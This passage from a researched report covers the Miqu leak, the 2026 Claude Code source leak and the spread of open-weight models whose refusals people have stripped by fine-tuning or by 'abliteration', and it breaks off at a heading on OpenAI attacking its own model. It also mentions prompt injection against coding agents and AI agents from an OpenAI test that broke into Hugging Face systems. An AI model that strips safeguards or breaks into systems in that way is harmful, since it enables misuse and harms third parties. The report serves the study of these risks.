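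Miqu performed well for a free model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported early community tests in which Miqu mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published. It sometimes beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only as a hosted service, and on one test it came second only to GPT-4. People excited by the leak ran these tests in a hurry, so the results are only a rough guide to the model's rank.

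Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January that Miqu came from Mistral, in a post that TechBriefly's *mistral medium leak miqu 70b and mistral 70b* (2024) reproduced. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. (A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a company recognise its own copy.) Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. It finished the main training on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023.

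Mensch did not name the customer or explain how Mistral had identified the source, though the watermark may have helped. He also did not confirm the popular belief that Miqu was an early version of Mistral Medium.

Mensch went to the model's Hugging Face page and suggested that the poster "Might consider attribution". Users were delighted, and one called it the funniest pull request of all time. As far as the press could tell, Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. Several users urged Mensch to publish the original at full precision, since the leaked version was already everywhere. Another objected that the model was stolen, that Mistral had been generous to leave it up, and that nobody would expect a games company to publish its source code just because someone had reverse-engineered the game.

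Mensch could make the joke because the model was four months old and Mistral had, by his account, distributed it "quite openly" and made good progress since. A takedown would also have achieved little once people had copied the files. Anlatan's leaked model, by contrast, was the product it was selling that week.

### From a quantized file back to a trainable model

Mistral's customer had received a quantized, or compressed, copy. That suits someone who only wants to run the model, but standard tools for fine-tuning and merging expect weights at higher precision, usually 16 bits, so users expanded the leaked file. By the time Mensch confirmed the leak, Labonne was recommending an expanded copy by a user called 152334H, and participants in the attribution thread wrote that people had made the conversion several times.

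The conversion is simple arithmetic. Take a 4-bit format in which a block of weights shares a scale factor of 0.01. If a weight was originally 0.0437, the quantizing software divides it by the scale, gets 4.37, and stores the nearest whole number, 4. To expand the file, another program multiplies the stored number by the scale:

4 × 0.01 = 0.0400

It then writes 0.0400 as a 16-bit number. The missing 0.0037 cannot be recovered, because every original value between 0.035 and 0.045 became the same 4. Expanding the weights from 4 bits to 16 makes the file four times as large without adding any information. The expanded Miqu, which Labonne called "unquantized", was therefore not the model that Mistral had trained.

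The larger file is useful because it can store the small changes that fine-tuning makes. Suppose fine-tuning calls for adding 0.0002 to the weight. In the 4-bit format, the nearest available values are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so rounding would erase the change. Near 0.04, a common 16-bit format has steps of about 0.00003, so it can record the change. Thousands of such changes can add up to new behaviour, and they may also repair some of the damage from rounding.

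A quantized model can also be fine-tuned without first expanding its weights. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged, so they can stay compressed while the small added matrices use higher precision. Quantization therefore made Miqu somewhat less accurate but did not stop the people who held it from developing it. A company that distributes only quantized copies keeps the best version of its model to itself, which has some commercial value, but it should assume that recipients can train the copies they have.

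### Models made from Miqu

Users then modified Miqu, as others had modified LLaMA. One fine-tuned an expanded copy and published the result both as a complete model and as a separate set of changes. This user described the base as a leaked Mistral model, "allegedly" an early Mistral Medium, and released the changes under CC-0, which waives the author's own rights but not Mistral's. Vicuna's makers had at first published only their changes and left users to obtain LLaMA themselves, but Miqu had no official source.

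Three other derivatives are larger than the original. One of them, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, is what its maker called a "frankenmerge", a model assembled from whole layers instead of averaged weights. A 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model has 80 layers. The maker interleaved layers of the expanded Miqu with other layers of the same model until there were 120. One way to do this is to stack layers 1–40, then 21–60, then 41–80, so that the middle 40 layers appear twice. The layers hold nearly all the weights, so 50% more layers gives roughly 50% more weights, or 103 billion in total.

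This process involves no training, so any benefit has to come from running some of the same calculations twice. The result needs testing because the layers were not trained to run in that order.

The same page lists miqu-1-120b, which extends the method to 120 billion weights, and miquliz-120b-v2.0, which combines Miqu with another model, lzlv. Other volunteers then quantized the 103-billion version again, to 2.4 bits per weight, which cut it from about 206 GB at 16 bits to about 31 GB. By then the weights had existed in five versions, of which Mistral had taken part in only the first two: the original, a compressed customer copy, an expanded copy, an enlarged model and a second compressed copy.

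The 103-billion-parameter model's maker openly named Miqu as its source and thanked CopilotKit, a platform for building AI assistants into other products, for its support. But naming the source did not provide a licence. Mensch had asked for credit without granting permission, and The Decoder could not establish whether Mistral planned a licensed release. A hobbyist could ignore the problem, but a business that put one of these models into a product would have depended on Mistral's continued tolerance.

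### Intrusion compared with a customer's copy

Anlatan's intruder had to get past access controls, but could then take anything in the repository, including the company's own programs and models it had not meant anyone to download. The person who leaked Miqu had no controls to get past, because Mistral had already delivered the file. But Mistral had chosen to send an older model, at reduced precision and with a watermark, and Mensch did not acknowledge that the leak exposed anything else.

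An operator that plans for a leak can give customers only what it can bear to lose, a choice it doesn't have when its network is breached. But it then depends on every employee of every recipient not to leak the model. LLaMA also leaked through someone Meta had approved. Two of these three leaks therefore required no break-in, though three famous cases are a poor guide to how often models leak each way.

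The two companies also had different remedies. Mistral knew which customer was responsible and could have ended the relationship or relied on any contract between them. Anlatan did not publicly identify its intruder and had to pursue people who got the model later, one web page at a time.

### Has anyone publicly confirmed a theft of weights?

The *International AI Safety Report* states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. Miqu does not contradict this, because Bengio and colleagues distinguish theft from leakage when they write that closed weights can escape through "theft or leakage", and an authorised recipient passing on a file fits leakage better. The angry user on the attribution thread who called Miqu stolen was using the word in a reasonable everyday sense, since the employee had no right to publish it. If that counts as theft, Mensch's post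 is a public confirmation and the report's statement is wrong.

The NovelAI case is harder to dismiss. An outsider broke in, and Anlatan announced the break-in and later swore that people were distributing its model without authorisation. Few historians or courts would doubt that the two events are connected, although Anlatan never expressly said that the intruder took the weights.

The better defence of the statement is its scope. Bengio and colleagues cover general-purpose AI, which they define as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and they discuss the theft of closed models that are very expensive to develop. NovelAI's model drew anime pictures and was built on a model that was free to download. On that reading, it falls outside the report, and the statement holds for leading general-purpose models. If the statement is meant to cover all model weights, it is too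 broad, because NovelAI is the exception.

Companies have also confirmed intrusions without mentioning any theft of weights. Bengio and colleagues cite an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In 2026 the AI music company Suno confirmed a hack, described in Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. The hacker claimed to have infected an employee with a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and used it to obtain credentials for GitHub and cloud services. The hacker reportedly took source code and a customer list. Such credentials might also give access to weights, depending on where a company stores them, but Engadget's article does not mention any.

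The public learned of the NovelAI and Miqu leaks because someone posted the files for everyone to download. A competitor or government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, and the operator might never find out. The short list of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence that thieves have published few valuable models, but much weaker evidence that they have stolen few.

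## The Claude Code leak of 2026: copied code without the weights

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant. People who downloaded the code could read it, change it and rewrite it in other programming languages. But Claude, the language model that the program depends on, stayed on Anthropic's servers, so they could not run it on their own machines as people who downloaded LLaMA, NovelAI's image generator or Miqu could run those models.

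### How the code got out

Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, and developers install it from npm, a public registry of software packages. Companies that want to keep their code private usually publish a compressed version that is very hard for people to read. Their tools can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the original. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included its source map. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, puts the total at roughly 1,900 files.

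The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file and posted about it on X. *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak*, by johnson00111, gives the time as 4:23 a.m. on the US east coast. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reported that people had copied the whole codebase to several GitHub projects within hours. Anthropic withdrew the version at about 8:00 that morning, according to an unsigned timeline by Red Posts, but by then it made little difference.

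Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step in the release process, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this to Nolan.

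An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. The next month, GitHub (2025) applied a takedown notice from Anthropic to 438 projects. Anthropic therefore had a year's warning, which makes the missing automation harder to excuse.

The same accident would be much less likely to release a leading model's weights. The source map was 59.8 MB, small enough to be included in a package without anyone noticing. A 140 GB model is more than 2,000 times as large, and a company has no reason to keep it in the folder it uses to build a small program.

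### What the program does and what the model does

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness, meaning all the software around the model that lets it act. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four core elements: a loop that keeps the work going, tools, management of the text the model receives, and controls on what the agent may do.

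*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows a request to fix a failing test through the system. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, its own standing instructions and relevant information about the project, and sends it to Claude. Claude then asks to use a tool, for example to open a file. The program checks whether the user's settings permit this, asks the user if necessary, performs the action and sends the result back. Claude may then ask to edit the file and run the test again, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

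A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Claude Code also shortens or drops older material before each call to the model. It saves a record of the session so that the user can resume later. Claude never opens a file or runs a command itself. Liu and colleagues cite a community estimate that only about 1.6% of the code is AI decision logic and the rest is supporting code. The estimate is rough, but it fits a design in which the model makes most of the decisions.

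Anyone with the source code can study how Anthropic words its instructions, designs its tools and manages long sessions. They can also connect the program to another model. Alibaba did this lawfully with a different agent, making Qwen Code by adapting Google's openly licensed Gemini CLI to its own Qwen models. A modified Claude Code would be limited by the capability of the model it used, and might do worse than expected because Anthropic designed the program around Claude.

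Someone who copies the code still needs an Anthropic account to get answers from Claude, so the company's server-side safeguards still apply and Claude keeps its trained-in refusals. The nearest substitute for the weights is distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

This also limits what a modified program can do. Jitterbit's *Why the Claude Leak is a Cautionary Tale* warns of a rewritten version whose publisher boasted of removing all guardrails and telemetry (the usage reports that a program sends to its maker). The publisher could remove only the checks in the program, such as a request for the user's approval before a risky command. Connecting the program to an open-weight model that no longer refuses anything could be dangerous, but most of the danger would come from the model. Free harnesses for such a model existed before the leak.

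### Copies and takedowns

Estimates of the number of copies vary widely. *Inside Claude Code* reports that users had forked the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic got it removed. A fork is a user's own copy of a GitHub project, which GitHub keeps linked to the original. GitHub initially recorded a takedown covering 8,100 projects. The larger figure may include forks of rewritten versions.

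heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes more than 8,100 takedown requests, but this confuses requests with projects. Anthropic's notice targeted a project called nirholas/claude-code and alleged that most of its forks infringed too, so GitHub disabled the entire network, as it had after Meta's LLaMA notice in 2023. Anthropic then withdrew most of the claim. According to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which quotes PC Mag, it reduced the notice to one project and 96 forks, or about 1% of the original number. Press reports that Anthropic had removed 8,000 copies of the leaked code were therefore probably far too high.

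Many of the other projects seem not to have contained the leaked code. Anthropic maintains a public GitHub page for Claude Code that does not include its source code, and the takedown hit people who had forked that page. The website Live in the Future names two of them, Danila Poyarkov and Daniel San. Poyarkov had simply forked the page, and San's fork held only documentation, examples and "skills", which are instruction files for the agent. GitHub had probably grouped the official page and the leaked copy in one network. Cherny said the over-reach was unintentional, and GitHub restored the affected forks. The technology writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown an abuse of copyright law, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

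GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of mistake years earlier by promising, in *A Better DMCA Process*, to leave forks alone unless a notice specifically identified them. But its exception for networks of more than 100 projects removes that protection where an error affects the most people.

### Claw Code, the rewrite

A programmer called Sigrid Jin rewrote Claude Code's core features in Python while others copied the leaked files. By Jin's account, as summarised by Claw Times, the work began at 4 a.m. on 31 March and was finished before sunrise. Jin used software that directs Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent. According to Slashdot, the stated aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown. The rewrite, called Claw Code, stayed online when GitHub disabled the direct copies.

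Claw Code's page called it a "clean-room" rewrite that copied no proprietary source. In a traditional clean-room project, one group studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the original, writes new code from that description. The same page says that Jin's session ran from "reading the original harness structure" to producing working Python, so the project does not seem to have separated the two jobs. That alone does not make the rewrite unlawful, because copyright protects the way a programmer wrote something, not the underlying methods. A court would have to compare the two programs to see how much of the original expression survived.

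Anthropic's own copyright claim also has a weakness, because AI reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code and US copyright protects only works with human authors. Mondaq concludes, with significant caveats, that Anthropic may still have copyright in the program. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* points out that Claw Code has the same problem. If AI also wrote most of it, its publishers may have little right to stop anyone from copying it.

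AI tools have made this kind of rewrite easy, which weakens takedowns as a remedy for leaked code. Holders of stolen weights can't avoid takedowns in the same way, because even a quantized or fine-tuned copy consists of numbers calculated from the original.

Claw Code became popular immediately. Its publishers variously claimed that it received 50,000, 72,000 and 100,000 stars in its first week. Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Barbaste and colleagues still put the count at roughly 100,000 in July, so most of the attention probably came at the start. By then OpenCode and Hermes, two open-source agents that did not originate in the leak, had about 184,000 and 212,000 stars. Claw Code's developers had kept working on it, and by July it was 96% Rust, a language suited to fast programs. On its page, they disclaimed any ownership of Anthropic's material and any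 connection with the company. Stars measure curiosity better than use, so it is unclear how many people rely on Claw Code for real work.

The original files were soon out of date. By July Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206, but outside researchers who wanted to read the source still had only the March copy. Barbaste et al. and Liu et al. both based their descriptions of Claude Code on that copy.

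### Did competitors gain much?

Claude Code had annualized revenue of $2.5 billion when its code leaked, according to VentureBeat, which called the code "a literal blueprint" for competitors. Axios wrote that rivals had received a free engineering education but that the leak would not sink Anthropic. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered the program, but the leak also revealed dozens of finished features that Anthropic had not yet released, which gave competitors a view of its plans. That advantage would shrink as Anthropic released or dropped the features.

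Rivals did imitate Claude Code in the months after the leak. Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July versions of several agents and found that OpenAI had adopted Claude Code's exact names for hooks, the points where users can attach their own scripts. OpenHands, an open-source agent, had become able to read Claude Code's plugins. This is weak evidence that the leak helped, because users write hooks and plugins themselves and their format is public. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had also been developing their own agents in public, so competitors already had good examples to study.

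Raschka argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that in many applications the harness matters as much as the model to an agent's performance, and that this helps explain why Claude Code can seem much more capable than the same model in an ordinary chat window. An experiment by Lin and colleagues, described by Barbaste and colleagues, supports this. Lin's group started with a harness that had a single tool and used software to improve it automatically. With the improved harness, the agent solved 71.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems, and the harness kept its advantages with other families of models.

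But a good harness can also be very small. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of about 100 lines, reportedly scored at least 74% on the same test in spring 2026, compared with 72.7% for Claude Code. The developers reported these scores themselves and used different models, so the comparison does not show that the smaller program is better. But it suggests that much of Claude Code's code is not needed to solve the task and is there for other purposes, such as safety, convenience and recovery from errors. Unlike Claude's weights, a harness is something a competent team could write itself, though reading the leaked code can save time.

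### Did attackers gain much?

A coding agent can delete files and run commands, so a flaw in its permission checks could harm its user. An attacker might hide instructions in a document, hoping the agent will read them and carry them out. Readable source code makes it easier to look for flaws in the checks that should stop the agent from doing so. Paz also worried that the code revealed details of Anthropic's internal systems that could help sophisticated attackers work around its safeguards.

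These concerns are reasonable, but the risk is limited. Attackers could already examine the compressed program on their own computers, though more slowly. Liu and colleagues describe several independent layers of protection, any of which can block an action. The model cannot switch them off because they run in separate code. Anthropic can also correct a flaw and send every user an updated program, which a developer cannot do for weights that other people hold. Old copies and rewrites would lack the correction unless somebody added it.

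Users' readiness to approve requests had always limited these protections more than any loss of secrecy could. Anthropic had found that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see, so it relied more on automatic boundaries than on repeated questions.

The best-documented harm was to people who searched for the leaked code. Jitterbit reports that the security company Zscaler found criminals publishing fake copies that contained backdoors, data-stealing programs and cryptocurrency miners. Some of these copies appeared in Google's search results. Thousands of programmers were eager to download the code, so the criminals could exploit the leak without understanding Claude Code.

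## Removing the refusals from a downloaded model

An operator cannot see what a thief does with a stolen model, but much of what people do with published weights is public, so researchers can count and test the altered versions. One popular alteration removes the refusals that the developer trained into the model. People who share these guardrail-free models usually label them "uncensored" or "abliterated".

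### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model learns most of what it knows in a long first stage of training on a huge amount of text. Its developer then trains it to refuse certain requests in a much shorter final stage. This changes how the model responds to a request for malicious software but leaves its knowledge of programming in place. In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article for a counterterrorism journal, Hadley (2026) describes such guardrails as a "thin layer" above a capable model.

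A little more training can overwrite a model's safety training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used low-rank fine-tuning to strip most of the safety training from a 70-billion-weight model for under $200. Another team needed only 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had refused.

A second method edits the weights directly, without further training. It came from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depended largely on movement in one direction in that space. When they removed this direction, the models became much more willing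 to answer, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Anyone with the weights can make the same change permanent and save the result as an ordinary model file. Hobbyists call this abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

Until late 2025, abliteration required a working knowledge of how these models are built. Then the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates the job. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports about 89 new guardrail-free models a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

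Larger models are harder to alter, but size has not prevented it. According to Hadley, people have removed refusals from large open-weight models within days of release, and researchers have done the same to Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors and found that the newer ones were not consistently more resistant. Some researchers are developing training methods to make refusals harder to remove.

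### What removal does to a model

Models described as "guardrail-free" often still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj gave a set of unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied with 18.8% of the requests, while the modified ones complied with 74.1% and refused or evaded the rest. In a separate test that Hadley ran for the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, two models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. The two studies used different prompts, models and scoring, so the differences between their results don't show which removal method works best.

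Researchers also disagree about how much ability a model loses. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models of 8 to 32 billion weights on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Removing the refusal direction lowered the worst-affected model's score from 74.7% to 72.6%, but four of the six scored slightly higher than before. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found much larger losses in four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their scores on hard mathematics, science and logic problems typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms.

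The choice of test may explain much of the difference. In the MMLU experiment, the model only had to answer with a single letter, while a long chain of reasoning gives a slightly damaged model many chances to make a mistake. If this is right, a model stripped of its refusals could seem undamaged in casual use and still fail at the difficult, multi-step work that would make it most dangerous or most useful.

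Removing refusals can also affect a model's judgement in ways that an ordinary test would miss. Fafuła's *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) gave original and abliterated models identical evidence and asked them to bet on markets. The abliterated models bet on a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often. They also used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own answers, although their decisions were as stable as before. Stated confidence fell in the Gemma models and rose in the Qwen models. None of the models predicted the market better than a coin toss. A business that removed refusals to avoid needless interruptions could therefore get overly optimistic advice.

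### Counting guardrail-free models

*The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, by the security company ThreatDown, gives the most widely quoted figures. It reports that people published 75 new guardrail-free models on Hugging Face in July 2025, and that the monthly figure peaked at 822 in April 2026, an elevenfold increase in nine months.

According to ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), researchers searched Hugging Face's public listings for names containing "abliterated", "uncensored", "heretic", "decensored" or "unfiltered". They found 15,865 uploads, or 6,644 distinct models after merging duplicates. Hugging Face's counter showed more than 22 million downloads of these models in the 30 days to 4 July 2026.

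The figures have several weaknesses. ThreatDown did not test the models, so it counted what publishers claimed. It also missed models without one of the five labels. These include the popular Dolphin family, which it left out because a search for "dolphin" also returns unrelated models. 10a Labs found Dolphin models behind 30% of the applications it studied. If ThreatDown based its monthly figures on what was still online in July 2026, they exaggerate the rise, because older models have had more time to be deleted. ThreatDown also sells protection against the attacks it warns about.

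Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and someone who starts a fresh cloud machine may download the same model again. But a company can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

Other counts use different definitions, which explains much of the variation in their totals. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the lineage of models and datasets on Hugging Face and used machine learning to infer which models lacked safeguards. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), an NPR report, gives the number of abliterated models listed on Hugging Face in May 2026.

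| Count | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, August 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj, September 2025 | Uploads that match a long list of keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs, March 2026 | Original uploads that an AI classifier judged to be deliberately uncensored | 3,471, plus 8,164 repackaged copies |
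| Hugging Face's listings, reported by WYSU, May 2026 | Abliterated models only | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| ThreatDown, July 2026 | Models with one of five labels, after merging duplicates | 6,644 |

The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' count, with over 19 million downloads, was a raw Mistral model that its developer had released without safeguards, so its downloads are not a measure of how many people want refusals removed. 10a Labs relied on a single pass by an AI classifier and did not measure its accuracy. But the average it found before Heretic, 89 new models a month, is close to ThreatDown's 75 for July 2025, and both found a steep rise afterwards. The growth is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

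These models are still a small part of what people share. The 8,608 uploads Sokhansanj counted made up less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face at the time. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model.

Most guardrail-free models come from a few well-known families. Meta's Llama accounted for about half of the uploads Sokhansanj studied. By March 2026, 10a Labs found that 57% of altered models were based on Western models, most often Llama, and 38% on Chinese ones, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese share of new uploads grew from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then settled close to half. 10a Labs thinks people chose Qwen because it was widely available, not because they preferred Chinese models. The most common sizes, 3 to 8 billion weights, are small enough to run on laptops and home graphics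 cards.

### Why deleting a model rarely removes it

Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or write malicious code. They are less clear about models that have only had their refusals removed. In early October 2026 the site removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found other models with similar advertising still online in November, and Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed only that one.

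Removing the original upload has little effect once others have copied it. 10a Labs found that outsiders had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, usually as a quantized version for home computers. One producer's 192 models had led to about 1,800 such copies. Only 24% of producers also repackage models.

Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, so 10a Labs suggests that acting against a few repackagers would affect availability more than acting against the many producers. This is reasonable, but the effect may be limited. One of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had finished collecting data, and copies derived from its 936 uploads remained in circulation. Repackaging is also largely automatic, so a newcomer could take over the work.

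Some enthusiasts are preparing for the main site to remove much more. LibreAGI is a members-only archive that uses BitTorrent, the same technology that spread the leaked LLaMA files. Its members keep copies of models on their own machines and earn credits for sharing them with one another. Sharing a model with only one surviving copy earns four times the basic rate, which encourages members to keep the files most likely to vanish.

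On 30 November 2026, LibreAGI's public catalogue listed 33 items, totalling about 936 GB. In *LibreAGI*, a post on a Korean programmers' forum, 9bow (2026) examined all of them and found that 23 were abliterated and 30 belonged to the Qwen family. The catalogue gives a digital fingerprint for each model's files, and all 33 items matched the originals on Hugging Face. It also includes the technical description that BitTorrent needs to recognise each set of files. If LibreAGI closed, someone could use these descriptions to set up a replacement, and members could keep sharing the files they already had.

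So far the copies are only a precaution, since all the original pages that the catalogue pointed to were still open to anyone on Hugging Face on 1 December. 9bow could not see the members' area, so it is unclear how many copies of each model exist. LibreAGI accepts only models already public under certain permissive licences, which should keep out stolen ones, but the method would work just as well for stolen files.

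Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, a larger project, offers links to open models that "can never be taken down". It lists more than 669,000 models as eligible, but an eligible model is not necessarily stored. Several of the popular models on its front page appeared to have only one person sharing them. If Hugging Face deleted such a model and that person switched off their computer, nobody could download it from Pirate Face.

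These archives also have uses unrelated to missing refusals. Developers delete or replace old models, and a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment needs the exact version the first team used. Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, praises the archive as a historical record and a tool for people who work with AI. The precautions that preserve a harmless translation model also preserve a model that will explain how to attack a hospital's network.

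### When defenders need a local model

In July 2026 Hugging Face itself needed a local model to investigate a break-in by AI agents. The agents, which OpenAI later said had come from one of its own tests, had broken into some of the site's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff set out to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

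The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines. They used it to work out the sequence of events, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They estimated that this took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and test a local model before they need one.

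This is strong evidence for the value of capable open-weight models, but weaker evidence for removing refusals. Hugging Face named the standard version of GLM-5.2 and did not mention altering it. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Hugging Face also said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

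Other defenders have had similar trouble with refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied requests from a US student competition in which teams defend computer networks. Telling a model that the work was authorised did not reliably reduce refusals and sometimes seemed to increase them. A model cannot check such a statement, and an attacker can make the same one.

Courts also have to handle violent and disturbing material. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested abliteration on models that refused to process descriptions of crimes. Refusals of safe prompts fell to zero on a standard test, and the altered model's summaries kept crucial details of offences that the original had sometimes left out. But compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. A court might accept that if only trained staff could use the model,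 but it would be a poor choice for a public website.

Weidmann objects to a small number of companies deciding what AI may discuss, and told WYSU that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". People who cannot get a direct answer about drugs, sex or politics have some reason to agree with him. His argument is weaker for detailed help with weapons, where the harm falls on people who had no say.

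### Demonstrated and feared misuse

The best-documented misuse is commercial. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications running on models without safeguards. The applications' services included erotic role-play, some of it involving children, and writing malicious code. One application reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. The researchers also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers to build substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* also reports that some cybercriminals use uncensored models.

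10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended guardrail-free models and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking, fraud or producing malware. This is a count of what people tried to build and doesn't measure how many victims there were. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, so most probably had few users. People began building applications at a faster rate in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, when it became easier to install such models with a single command.

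There is much less evidence about terrorism. WYSU reports that someone in a chat room supporting the Islamic State group claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. Nobody has shown that the claim was true or that the answers were any good. Hadley cites more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI acted as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths, but does not say that any involved a model without guardrails.

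ThreatDown's own research suggests that many criminals don't use these models. The company examined several criminal AI services and found that they mostly resold access to ordinary hosted models from companies such as Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba. Sivesind (2026), in *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*, adds that some were fake and that custom-trained criminal models were rare. ThreatDown also states that the guardrail-free models it had counted did not cause the intrusion at Hugging Face.

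This evidence is biased towards hosted models, because investigators can trace a website to its suppliers but have no such trail when a criminal runs a model at home. There is therefore likely to be more local misuse than has been documented, but nobody knows how much more.

Hadley mainly fears that a model stripped of its refusals would suit terrorists because it is cheap, adaptable and private. Sceptics reply that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that many predicted threats remain hypothetical. Hadley accepts most of their reasoning but thinks it supports his conclusion. If terrorists prefer simple, available tools, he argues, a downloadable model that never refuses is such a tool.

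But in his own tests, about a third of all answers gave real help with violence, although 25 of the 27 models still had their guardrails. Changing the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. A determined person can therefore often get help without removing a model's refusals. Removing them makes that help more reliable and hides the request from any operator. This adds to the danger, but by less than it would if models always refused before the change and always complied after it.

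The danger also depends on the underlying model's capabilities, which are increasing quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its restrictions. ThreatDown predicted in July 2026 that models comparable to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted vulnerability-finding model, would reach criminal marketplaces within about six months.

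## Can weights be made hard to misuse? The gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance experiments

Anyone who holds a model's files can remove its refusals, as the thousands of guardrail-free models on Hugging Face show. The harm a copy can do therefore depends mostly on what the model knows and how much its holder can teach it. Two experiments published in August 2025 examined these factors. Before deciding whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible. Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models without certain hazardous biology texts, then measured how much work it took to teach the models that material.

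### OpenAI's attack on its own model

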